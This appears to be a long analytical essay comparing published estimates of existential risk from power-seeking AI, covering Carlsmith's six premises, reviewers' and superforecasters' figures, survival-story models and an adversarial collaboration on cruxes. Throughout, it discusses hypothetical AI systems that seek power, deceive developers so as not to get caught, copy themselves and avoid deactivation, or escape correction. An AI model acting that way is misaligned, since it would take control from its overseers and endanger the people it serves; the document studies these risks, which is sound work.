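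The link could also lower the risk. Some critics think that an AI clever enough to beat humanity would be easier to give the intended goal. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be very clever or only fairly clever. A very clever AI has a 0.8 chance of being able to take over and a 0.2 chance of being misaligned, while a fairly clever one has a 0.2 chance of being able to take over and a 0.8 chance of being misaligned. Each probability again averages 0.5, but the chance of both falls to 0.16. Critics who think the combination is impossible put that chance at 0.

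### Rohin Shah's estimate

Rohin Shah, lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, published a calculation much like this one in 2020, in a comment on *Critical review of The Precipice*. That forum post is about a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next century at about 10%.

The reviewer thought Ord's figure was far too high. He gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at essentially everything within a century. He then gave a 10% chance to each of three further steps: that this AI would gain the power to dominate humanity, that it would have a reason to, and that it would either cause extinction or stay in control permanently. He treated the steps as roughly independent and multiplied their probabilities to get 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's figure.

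Shah put the probability of sufficiently capable AI at 80%. He then imagined a scenario in which a large fraction of the world's AI systems wanted to usurp power and coordinated to do it. He gave about a 10% chance that they would have the motive and about a 95% chance that they would have the ability, and rounded the product to 10%. He also gave a 99% chance that the result would be permanent. Multiplying 80%, 10% and 99% gave him about 8%.

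Shah and the reviewer agreed almost exactly about the motive. Most of the gap between 0.05% and 8% comes from their different views on achievement, meaning whether AI could take power and whether it would keep it. The reviewer argued that dictators such as Stalin rose by political scheming and winning loyalty, and that an AI without a body would struggle to do the same. Shah replied that an AI could deal with people through a laptop screen, as people were doing with each other during the COVID-19 pandemic. The reviewer also thought that an AI in charge might later change its goals and treat people better. Shah considered this possible but gave it less than a 1% chance.

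Shah also put his own numbers on the reviewer's scenario, which he took to involve a single dominant AI. He gave one system only a 5% chance of getting that far ahead, because he expected there to be many. But he raised the probability of the motive from 10% to 30%, because an AI that gained such a lead would probably have taken people by surprise, and they would then be less likely to have solved the problem of its goals. His total was about 1.2%. It would have been about 0.4% if he had kept the motive at 10%, so allowing for the link between the two beliefs tripled his estimate.

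### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known detailed calculation is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He divides the argument into six steps, or premises, and gives each one a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

The premises are about AI that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. The AI also makes and carries out plans, and understands reasonably well what would follow from gaining power over people. Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation.

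| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product | Closest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such AI | 65% | 65% | *C* |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | *C* |
| AI that won't seek power is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | *S* |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | *S* and *A* |
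| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | *A* |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Neither |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he said his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

If the damage premise is counted as part of *S*, his original figures imply a *C* of 52%, an *S* of 26% and an *A* of 40%. His remaining figure, 95%, is a judgement about how bad disempowerment would be. But the premises don't correspond exactly to the two difficulties, and the reasons affect how readers should interpret a low or high number.

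#### Specification

The premise about building safe AI is the closest to specification difficulty. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build AI that would not seek power in unintended ways in any situation, but his premise covers only the situations the AI actually meets. An AI with a bad goal counts as safe under this premise if people keep it away from every opportunity to act on that goal. So a forecaster could reject the premise because they expect either training or restrictions to work well.

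He put the premise at only 40% partly because he thought training hard against visible power-seeking might be quite effective. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and fear of liability to make companies wary of deploying AI they were unsure about. This last reason has more to do with companies' incentives than with either difficulty.

The damage premise mixes the two difficulties more thoroughly. To cause a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, an AI has to have the wrong goal and get past whoever is trying to stop it. Carlsmith doubted the premise mainly because people might heed warnings from weaker systems, the AI's abilities might be limited, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid such expensive mistakes. Two people could both give this premise 10%, one because they think AI will be well behaved and the other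 because they think people will quickly unplug it.

#### Achievement and correction

The premise about disempowerment corresponds to opposed achievement, but Carlsmith's 40% for it depends on people as well as AI. An AI may be an excellent hacker, but it has to beat the defences of its time, which other AI may have strengthened. Carlsmith calls it "correction" when people notice an AI's power-seeking and stop it. A laboratory can fairly easily shut down an AI it sees trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, but an AI that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers is much harder to get rid of.

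A frightening accident might also lead to recalls, new laws or even a worldwide ban on some systems. Accidents at nuclear power stations helped persuade countries such as the US to build fewer stations. But Carlsmith thinks relying on warnings would be too optimistic. An AI that developers penalise for lying may learn only not to get caught. More capable systems will be better at predicting what people will catch, so warnings could become rarer even if the problem remains. Some companies may also carry on despite the warnings. He compares this to climate change, which continues even though the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896.

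People's ability to correct a dangerous AI therefore depends partly on their ability to give an AI the goal they intend. If nobody knows how to build an AI with the intended goal, people can switch off one dangerous system but may well replace it with another. A forecaster who becomes more pessimistic about setting goals should probably raise the probability of disempowerment as well as the probabilities of the earlier premises.

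*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses claims that are related to Carlsmith's but fit the three-factor model better. It separates the claim that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power from the claim that this will permanently disempower humanity. This makes it easier to tell from a forecaster's answers whether the forecaster doubts that such systems will seek power or doubts that they will succeed.

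Carlsmith warned against taking his numbers too seriously. In comments on a draft, he said that when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

### Do many steps make the answer too low?

Nate Soares objected to Carlsmith's method as well as his numbers. He argued that people hesitate to call any claim nearly certain because it feels overconfident, so each added step lowers their final answer. Someone who gives 90% to each of six premises ends up with 53% (0.9<sup>6</sup>). To reach 90% overall, they would have to give each premise more than 98%. Yudkowsky calls this error the "multiple stage fallacy".

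Splitting a single premise has the same effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks a claim is 80% likely, then divides it into three parts and gives each part 80%. The product is 51%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new. Each part would need about 93% for the product to match the original 80%.

Carlsmith had listed this bias himself, along with two other problems. One is that people struggle to imagine that the earlier premises are true. When asked whether AI could disempower humanity, they may picture today's world, in which governments have plenty of time to respond, instead of the world those premises describe, in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage because earlier responses failed.

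He also accepted that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. For instance, a scientist might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, even without a strong incentive to. His 5% is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, given his other beliefs, and he suggested adding a percentage point or two for these cases. Soares thinks it may be more natural to start from the many routes to catastrophe than from one route with many steps, which would make the risk from these other cases much more important to the estimate.

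Carlsmith replied that using fewer steps can cause the opposite error. A short, vivid story about AI taking over may seem more likely than it is because the listener doesn't notice how many separate things have to happen. Some events do require many conditions, and finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

As a check, he wrote a version with only three premises. He gave a 65% chance that people will be able to build such AI, a 35% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, and a 20% chance that the unsafe ones would cause an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. He also reversed the premises to describe ways for things to go well, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. As he admitted, these checks do little to remove bias from his estimate, because he had grown used to the six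 premises and was trying to keep his numbers consistent.

Soares's objection is a good reason to distrust a low total from someone who gave 70% or 80% to every premise. It is less convincing against Carlsmith, who gave two of his premises only 40% and explained his doubts about each. A critic who argues for a much higher number has to explain why those particular doubts are wrong. Carlsmith also lowered his estimate because he thought such specific visions of the future usually turn out to be mistaken. On the other hand, he worried that being surrounded by people who took AI risk seriously had influenced him.

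### Estimating the chance of safety

The forecaster Eli Lifland suggested asking how humanity could reach lasting safety. He worried that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to consider whether a particular AI would defeat humanity. The danger passes only if every developer who could build such an AI avoids deploying it, including careless ones who start years later. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying one, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did, so a reader who thought only about a typical developer would miss most of the risk.

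Carlsmith answered that the chance of an excellent future depends on too many other things, such as people misusing well-behaved AI and disasters unrelated to AI. But he agreed that it matters whether the world can reach a point where nobody deploys AI that takes over, and that he could have emphasised this more. Lifland's suggestion is most useful for checking *C* and *S*, which depend on everyone who might build an AI, even though they sound like facts about a single one.

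A fuller calculation of this kind comes from Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*. They describe four ways for humanity to survive:

- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, so nobody builds extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would lead to it.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
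- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to.

They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. Disaster happens only if the holes line up. If *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* are the chances that each way succeeds after those before it have failed, then

*P*(doom) = (1 − *t*) × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *o*).

This has the same form as the three-factor model. *C* corresponds to both plateaus failing, *S* roughly to alignment failing, and *A* roughly to oversight failing. A forecaster who gives each layer a 50% chance of working gets a 6.25% risk of catastrophe. The risk is 0.01% if each layer has a 90% chance of working, and 65.6% if each has a 10% chance.

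This framing changes who has to defend a claim. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a reply by Kate Vredenburgh, points out that debates about AI normally assume humanity will survive and then consider what could go wrong. Cappelen and colleagues start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then look for ways out. They argue that anyone who dismisses the risk must be unreasonably confident in them. Whether this is true depends on what counts as dismissing the risk. With four ways out, a forecaster needs to give each only about a 68% chance of working to bring the risk down to 1%. That doesn't seem unreasonable if they fail independently, as the calculation assumes.

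The two beliefs may not be independent. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Since there is no disaster, nobody bans further research, and by 2040 a stronger AI gets past the old technology and destroys humanity. In this scenario, successful oversight in 2030 makes a ban less likely. A forecaster can account for this by multiplying conditional probabilities, but only if they notice the connection.

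Adding layers lowers the estimate, just as adding premises does. The philosopher Leonard Dung proposed a further way to survive, in which well-behaved AI systems restrain misaligned ones. If this had a 50% chance of working after every other layer had failed, the 6.25% would fall to about 3.1%. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, because there may be ways to survive that they haven't listed. They doubt that it overestimates the risk by much, and think that oversight, broadly understood, already covers most of Dung's proposal.

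Carlsmith's six premises are together enough for a catastrophe, but one could happen without them, so the probability that all six hold is a lower bound. A catastrophe requires all four survival stories to fail, but their failure may not be enough to cause one, so the probability that all four fail is an upper bound. If a forecaster estimated both with the same definition of catastrophe and the same deadline, a wide gap between the bounds would suggest that one of the lists had left out something important.

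The published figures can't serve as such a pair because they cover different periods. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. The difference matters most for oversight, which has to keep working throughout. If AI had a steady 0.1% chance each year of escaping control and destroying humanity, the risk would be about 5% over 50 years and about 63% over 1,000 years. Cappelen and colleagues expect safety to improve too, but unevenly, with new abilities sometimes getting ahead of the methods for controlling them. A forecaster can therefore think takeover is hard in any given decade but likely eventually.

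### Similar totals from different beliefs

Shah's estimate, Carlsmith's original estimate and the estimate of the forecaster who gives every survival story a 50% chance all fall between 5% and 8%. Putting them into the three-factor model shows that they have little else in common.

| | Rohin Shah | Carlsmith, original figures | Cappelen and colleagues, 50% per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C* | 80% | 52% | 25% |
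| *S* | 10% | 26% | 50% |
| *A* | 95% | 40% | 50% |
| Further step | 99% | 95% | None |
| **Total** | About 8% | About 5% | About 6% |
| **Total if *S* were 100%** | About 75% | About 20% | About 13% |

The bottom row supposes that each forecaster became certain that powerful AI would be misaligned and seek power, with their other estimates unchanged. Catastrophe would then be likely on Shah's figures, because his low total comes almost entirely from his expectation that AI won't want to take over. On Carlsmith's figures, the chance would be one in five, because he also seriously doubted that dangerous AI would be built by 2070 and that it would succeed in taking over. Two people who both publish a total of about 5%, without the estimates behind it, may therefore disagree completely about which evidence should worry them.

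## How much of the spread in published estimates do the two beliefs explain?

Two forecasters can agree about one of the difficulties and still publish totals that are far apart. Carlsmith's report is useful for studying this because most of its reviewers gave their own probabilities for his six premises. His employer had asked a dozen people to criticise the report, including several philosophers and others who worked on AI. The reviewers' totals for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 ran from 0.00002%, or one in five million, to more than 77%.

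Nine of the reviewers gave a number for every premise. The table lists their figures with Carlsmith's original ones, from the lowest total to the highest. The first column of figures is the product of the probabilities for his first two premises, and the last is the total each person stated.

| | People can build powerful AI and have strong reasons to | Safe AI is much harder to build | AI causes over $1 trillion of damage | Humanity permanently loses power | This is a catastrophe | Stated total |
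|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 15% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 24% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 20% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 45% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 44% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Joe Carlsmith | 52% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Neel Nanda | 33% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
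| Ben Levinstein | 49% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 59% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 69% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

The other three reviewers did not give a separate estimate for every premise. Soares gave 85% to the first premise, 95% to something like the premise about safe AI, and 95% to everything after that. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that number "much too low". The philosopher David Wallace put the risk at about 2%, mainly because he saw only a 10% chance that people would be able to build such AI by 2070. An anonymous computer scientist put it below 0.001%, after putting the chance of disempowerment far below 1%.

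Some of this disagreement is no larger than one person's uncertainty. In the final version of his report, Carlsmith varied his own answers and got a range of about 1% to 40%. The estimates of five of the nine other people in the table fall within that range.

### Two pairs of reviewers

Garfinkel and Kokotajlo disagree about specification, but most of the gap between their totals comes from other premises. Kokotajlo put a 75% probability on the premise that safe AI will be much harder to build, and Garfinkel put 15% on it. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy in practice to select for AI that doesn't seek power, and he distrusted the comparison between training and human evolution. If he had accepted Kokotajlo's 75% and changed nothing else, his total would have risen only from 0.4% to 2%.

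The rest of the gap comes from other premises. Kokotajlo expected powerful AI much sooner, with even odds that it would arrive by about 2030. He also expected governments and companies to respond badly to warnings, if any useful warnings came. When each man's answers are multiplied together, the results differ by a factor of 108. The premise about safe AI contributes a factor of 5, and the premises about damage and disempowerment together contribute a factor of 5.7. The remaining factor of almost 4 comes mostly from timing.

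The anonymous engineer and Lifland nearly agree about specification. The engineer is slightly more pessimistic, giving the premise about safe AI 80% where Lifland gives it 75%. But multiplying Lifland's answers gives a total 13 times as high, because he put the chance that misaligned AI would cause a trillion dollars of damage at 90%, and the engineer put it at 10%. With Lifland's answer to that question, the engineer's total would have been about 20%.

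### Splitting the spread by premise

Pairs are easy to choose so that they support a favourite theory. A fairer method uses everyone at once. It starts by replacing each probability with its logarithm, because multiplying numbers is equivalent to adding their logarithms. If *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>6</sub> are a forecaster's answers to the six premises and *P* is their product, then

ln *P* = ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>6</sub>.

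The variance of ln *P* measures how widely the forecasters' totals spread. Since ln *P* is a sum, its variance divides exactly into six parts, one for each premise. The share belonging to premise *k* is

share<sub>*k*</sub> = Cov(ln *p<sub>k</sub>*, ln *P*) / Var(ln *P*).

Covariance (Cov) measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. A premise has a large share if forecasters disagree about it a lot and those who think it likely tend to reach high totals. If all forecasters give a premise the same probability, its share is zero. A share can be negative if forecasters who think the premise likely tend to reach low totals for other reasons.

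The shares below are a new calculation from the reviewers' published answers. The first column of results covers Carlsmith and the eight reviewers other than Thorstad. The second adds Thorstad, whose answers are extreme enough to dominate any calculation that includes them.

| Premise | Without Thorstad | With Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI by 2070 | 20% | 1% |
| They have strong incentives to | 2% | 9% |
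| Safe AI is much harder to build | 25% | 47% |
| AI causes over $1 trillion of damage | 17% | 6% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 25% | 36% |
| This is a catastrophe | 11% | Under 1% |

The three premises closest to the two difficulties are those about safe AI, damage, and disempowerment. Together they account for 67% of the spread when Thorstad is excluded and 90% when he is included. The safe AI premise, which comes closest to being purely about specification, accounts for a quarter of the spread when he is excluded. The damage and disempowerment premises together account for 42% in both cases.

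Without Thorstad, most of the remaining third comes from disagreement about whether powerful AI will exist by 2070. This question partly overlaps with the two beliefs. Someone who thinks AI will struggle with complicated work, even with people's help, has a reason to expect powerful AI later. Wallace suspected that understanding an AI's goals is closely connected with understanding how to build such AI, so his 10% for the first premise partly reflects a view about specification. The two-thirds figure may therefore be too low, but it's impossible to tell from the numbers by how much.

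The group is too small for precise percentages. Dropping Garfinkel cuts the share of the spread explained by the premise about safe AI from 25% to 13%, while adding Thorstad raises it to 47%. The combined share for damage and disempowerment is steadier, staying between 39% and 51% whichever of the nine people is left out. But someone who wrote a report on AI risk and nine people who agreed to review it don't represent researchers, forecasters or the public, and a different group might have disagreed about other things.

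Using logarithms also affects the result, because a fall from 1% to 0.1% counts as much as a fall from 50% to 5%. On this scale, the gap between Thorstad and Garfinkel is about twice the gap between Garfinkel and Kokotajlo, even though Thorstad and Garfinkel differ by less than half a percentage point. A government deciding whether to worry about AI would probably treat Thorstad and Garfinkel as roughly in agreement, so the column without Thorstad is more useful for that purpose.

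Reviewers who were more pessimistic about one difficulty also tended to be more pessimistic about the other. Among the nine, the correlation between the logarithm for safe AI and the combined logarithm for damage and disempowerment is about 0.4. The method divides this overlap evenly between the premises involved. It can't show whether a forecaster reasoned from one difficulty to the other or is just gloomy about AI in general.

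### AI's ability and people's response

Attributing the 42% for damage and disempowerment to achievement difficulty would be wrong, or at least incomplete, because the reviewers' reasons show that many of them were thinking about people as much as AI.

The clearest example is the engineer, who gave only a 10% chance of serious damage, mostly out of optimism that people would notice warnings and correct the problem in time. The engineer does not seem to have expected AI to be weak, and gave a 90% chance that AI which had done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity, higher than Lifland's 80%. The engineer also thought Carlsmith's comparison with climate change was misleading, because far fewer organisations will be able to build such AI than can emit greenhouse gases.

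Aschenbrenner thought people could correct misaligned AI fairly easily, unless AI's abilities improved explosively or many systems kept up a long deception together. He expected people to have good cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from other AI. His 20% estimate for disempowerment is therefore a forecast of whether AI would achieve its goals despite opposition, and it depends on what defenders do as well as on how capable AI is.

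Soares expected people to respond so incompetently that they would probably fail even if the technical problem were not very hard. A forecaster who shared his view of institutions could think goals are fairly easy to specify and still publish a high total probability of catastrophe. Soares also doubted that there would be many useful warnings, because an AI's abilities would have to fall within a narrow range for it to do great damage and still be correctable.

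Levinstein wanted the report to pay more attention to people giving AI power voluntarily. If they did, an AI might disempower humanity without overcoming much opposition, so we could infer little about this premise from a forecaster's view of AI's ability to win a conflict. Nanda suggested treating warnings as a separate variable, which would have helped separate doubts about AI's abilities from confidence in people's response.

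### What superforecasters thought

A second group answered the same questions in 2022 and 2023. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for a review by *superforecasters*, generalist forecasters with a strong record on short-range questions. Twenty-one of them, ten of whom the company classed as AI experts, first answered alone. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and everyone could update their answers in May 2023. The group figures below are the medians of each person's last answers.

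| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI by 2070 | 65% | 80% | × 1.2 |
| They have strong incentives to | 80% | 90% | × 1.1 |
| Safe AI is much harder to build | 40% | 58% | × 1.5 |
| AI causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | ÷ 2.6 |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | ÷ 8 |
| This is a catastrophe | 95% | 40% | ÷ 2.4 |
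| **Product of the six** | 5.1% | 0.2% | ÷ 25 |
| **Stated total** | 5% | 1% | ÷ 5 |

The superforecasters were more inclined than Carlsmith to think that safe AI would be harder to build than dangerous AI that people might still want to use. They also thought powerful AI was more likely to arrive by 2070. If they had agreed with him about the last three premises, their overall estimate would have been about 10%, twice his. Their estimate was instead lower than his because they doubted that misaligned AI would do enormous damage and doubted even more that it would go on to disempower humanity.

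Their estimate for the disempowerment premise alone lowers their total eightfold. If they had used Carlsmith's 40% for that premise and kept their other answers, their total would be 1.7% instead of 0.2%. Their total is therefore low because of their views on opposed achievement, including people's ability to correct a dangerous AI, and despite their views on specification.

#### A partly ethical premise

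The last premise lowers the superforecasters' total by another factor of 2.4, and disagreement about it is partly ethical. Two people could predict the same events after AI takes control and still disagree about whether those events were a catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this question as substantially philosophical, so he is less inclined to defer to people whose skill is forecasting.

Carlsmith gives this premise 95% but admits that he hasn't thought about it very much. He mentions several reasons for giving a lower figure, such as the possibility that the AI systems in charge might be conscious and enjoy their lives, or might share some of humanity's values. He doubts that all sufficiently intelligent minds come to pursue what is right. He allows that people may eventually decide to share power with AI, but thinks they should do so deliberately.

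Some answers to this premise also include a view about specification. Aschenbrenner gave it only 50%, partly because he thought the values of AI that escaped correction would probably be only slightly wrong. That is a prediction about what training produces. He added that those values might be better than human ones, which is an ethical judgement. Tarsney, who gave 80%, thought it plausible that humans in these scenarios should have given the AI power but didn't.

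Even without the last premise, the superforecasters' medians imply about a 0.5% chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2070, and Carlsmith's figures imply 5.4%, roughly ten times as much.

#### Disagreement among the superforecasters

Individual estimates vary widely, which the medians don't show. Two superforecasters gave 100% to the premise that safe AI would be much harder to build. One also gave the damage premise 100% and reached a total of 12%, while the other gave it 0.001% and reached 0.000002%, six million times lower.

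Nineteen of the original twenty-one gave answers that allow the same variance calculation. Of the other two, one gave a probability of zero, which has no logarithm, and one skipped a question. Damage and disempowerment account for about 78% of the spread in the products of the nineteen people's probabilities, the last premise for about 21%, and safe AI for about 3%. Two people with extremely small probabilities strongly influence those figures. Without them, damage and disempowerment account for 73% and safe AI for 15%.

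Specification therefore explains less of the disagreement among superforecasters than among the reviewers. The superforecasters may still have thought specification was important, since half of those who answered this question when working alone gave it 50% or more. But they differed much more about whether AI with the wrong goals would do damage on a very large scale, and a belief people share can't explain much of the difference between their totals.

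#### Products and stated totals

One superforecaster stated a total of 15%, but their answers multiply to 0.4%. Another stated 5%, but their answers multiply to 0.007%. They may have misread the last question as applying only if powerful AI exists, or they may have trusted their overall judgement more than the six steps. Among the reviewers, Kokotajlo shared Soares's worry that estimates with many steps come out too low. He stated 65%, although his answers multiply to 44%. The variance calculation covers only differences in the products, so it leaves out any belief that led someone to state a total different from their product.

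Group medians cause a further problem, because the median of people's totals can differ from the product of their median answers. When the original superforecasters worked alone, the product of their median answers was 0.9%, but their median total was 0.3%. By May 2023, the medians for the last three premises had all fallen and the product was down to 0.2%, but the median total had risen to 1%. New participants had joined, which may explain part of the change.

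The superforecasters' answers to a differently worded question implied a higher risk. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that losing control of it would lead to extinction or drastically reduce humanity's potential by 2200. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, more than twice their total for Carlsmith's six premises. The later deadline would raise the figure even if their view of the danger were the same. But a two-step estimate is also less prone than a six-step one to the bias that Soares describes.

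Definitions also caused confusion. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that people would be able to build the kind of AI Carlsmith describes by 2070, twice their chance for AGI. These answers don't contradict each other, because the definitions differ, but Carlsmith has questioned whether the definitions differ enough to justify the gap. One participant gave two complete sets of answers because it was unclear how well an AI had to understand the value of gaining power over people. Carlsmith had warned that his premises weren't precise enough for a prediction market, and that people who disagreed about a premise might be interpreting it differently.

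### How the estimates have changed

Most of the reviewers answered in 2021 or 2022, before GPT-4 came out. Carlsmith's 5% estimate dates from April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. His note announcing the change gives a new total but no new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell directly from it which belief changed.

If his only change had been to become certain that people would be able to build powerful AI by 2070, his product would have risen from 5.1% to 7.9%. If he had also become certain about the incentives, it would have risen to 9.9%. So faster progress in AI can hardly explain the whole increase. Either he had also become more pessimistic about at least one of the later premises, or he was giving more weight to catastrophes that don't fit all six.

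The superforecasters' results moved him slightly the other way in 2023. People with good forecasting records had considered the question and reached lower estimates, which made him somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning. The shift was small because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how much their skill at short-range questions applied to events decades away. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

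Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, speaking for himself, he gave AI a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species. This figure has no end date and isn't limited to his six premises, so it may not be a further increase on his 2022 estimate.

The reasons Carlsmith gave in 2025 are largely about specification. He had spent much of the year writing up the plan he considered most promising for aligning superintelligent AI, and this made him more pessimistic. The plan relies on the problem being easier than expected, or on weaker AI systems solving it. People would have little experience with those systems and would struggle to check their work, and some of the systems might be trying to undermine it. He also has some sympathy with the argument that it is easy to write an instruction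 not to take over the world, and that the hard part is building AI that obeys it.

The answers to the first premise are probably the most out of date, because AI has advanced a lot since people gave them. Agreeing on that premise would narrow the spread in the totals but still leave a wide gap. Suppose Carlsmith and the eight reviewers other than Thorstad were all certain that people would be able to build powerful AI by 2070 and would have strong incentives to do so. If their other answers stayed the same, the products of their answers would still run from 1.7% for Garfinkel to 63% for Kokotajlo.

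## What do surveys and structured debates find behind the disagreement?

Carlsmith's premises show where forecasters disagree, but only on the questions he chose to ask. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) took a more open-ended approach. It brought together people who disagreed strongly about AI and paid them to spend two months working out why.

In FRI's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views, although participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for concern, while others thought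 the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

### Two months of argument

For the follow-up, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff suggested the first candidates for the concerned group. FRI chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups isn't an estimate of how divided experts are in general.

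The project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and then looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change what they believed. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

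The two groups barely converged. The median sceptic's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's went from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason.

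Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap. In a survey at the end of the project, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Adversarial collaborations often fail to change minds on other subjects too. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. When Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published their study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, they changed the subtitle from the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration to its "limits".

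### What would change their minds?

The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the most promising and about an hour each on four. For each crux, they estimated how likely the event was, usually by 2030, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers then worked out what each person's estimate of the catastrophe's likelihood should be if the event didn't happen.

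The question that would narrow the gap most was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the outside world. Even so, the answer would narrow the gap only slightly.

A sceptic and a concerned participant, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, show how the calculation works. Blake started at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the evaluators found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, so the gap would grow to 30.3 points. If they didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. If *q* is the probability that they find the abilities, then

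expected gap = *q* × 30.3 + (1 − *q*) × 19.2.

Combining Blake's and Yael's forecasts gives a *q* of about 22%, so the expected gap is roughly one point smaller than the original gap. Using a slightly different measure, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer would remove 5.35% of the disagreement. Most of that reduction comes from Yael becoming less worried if the evaluators find nothing. If they did find the abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%.

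The table gives each group's median estimates of catastrophe. The last column is the median result across all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned group, if it happens / if not | Sceptics, if it happens / if not | Expected effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% | Narrows by 5.4% |
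| The computing power needed for top performance in a major field of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 32% / 23.1% | 0.3% / 0.1% | Narrows by 1.4% |
| Top superforecasters become over 90% sure that technology capable of causing extinction will exist by 2100 | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% | None |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree that a theoretical solution to alignment should work | 2% / 23.8% | 0.1% / 0.1% | Widens by 2.0% |
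| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% | Widens by 10.3% |

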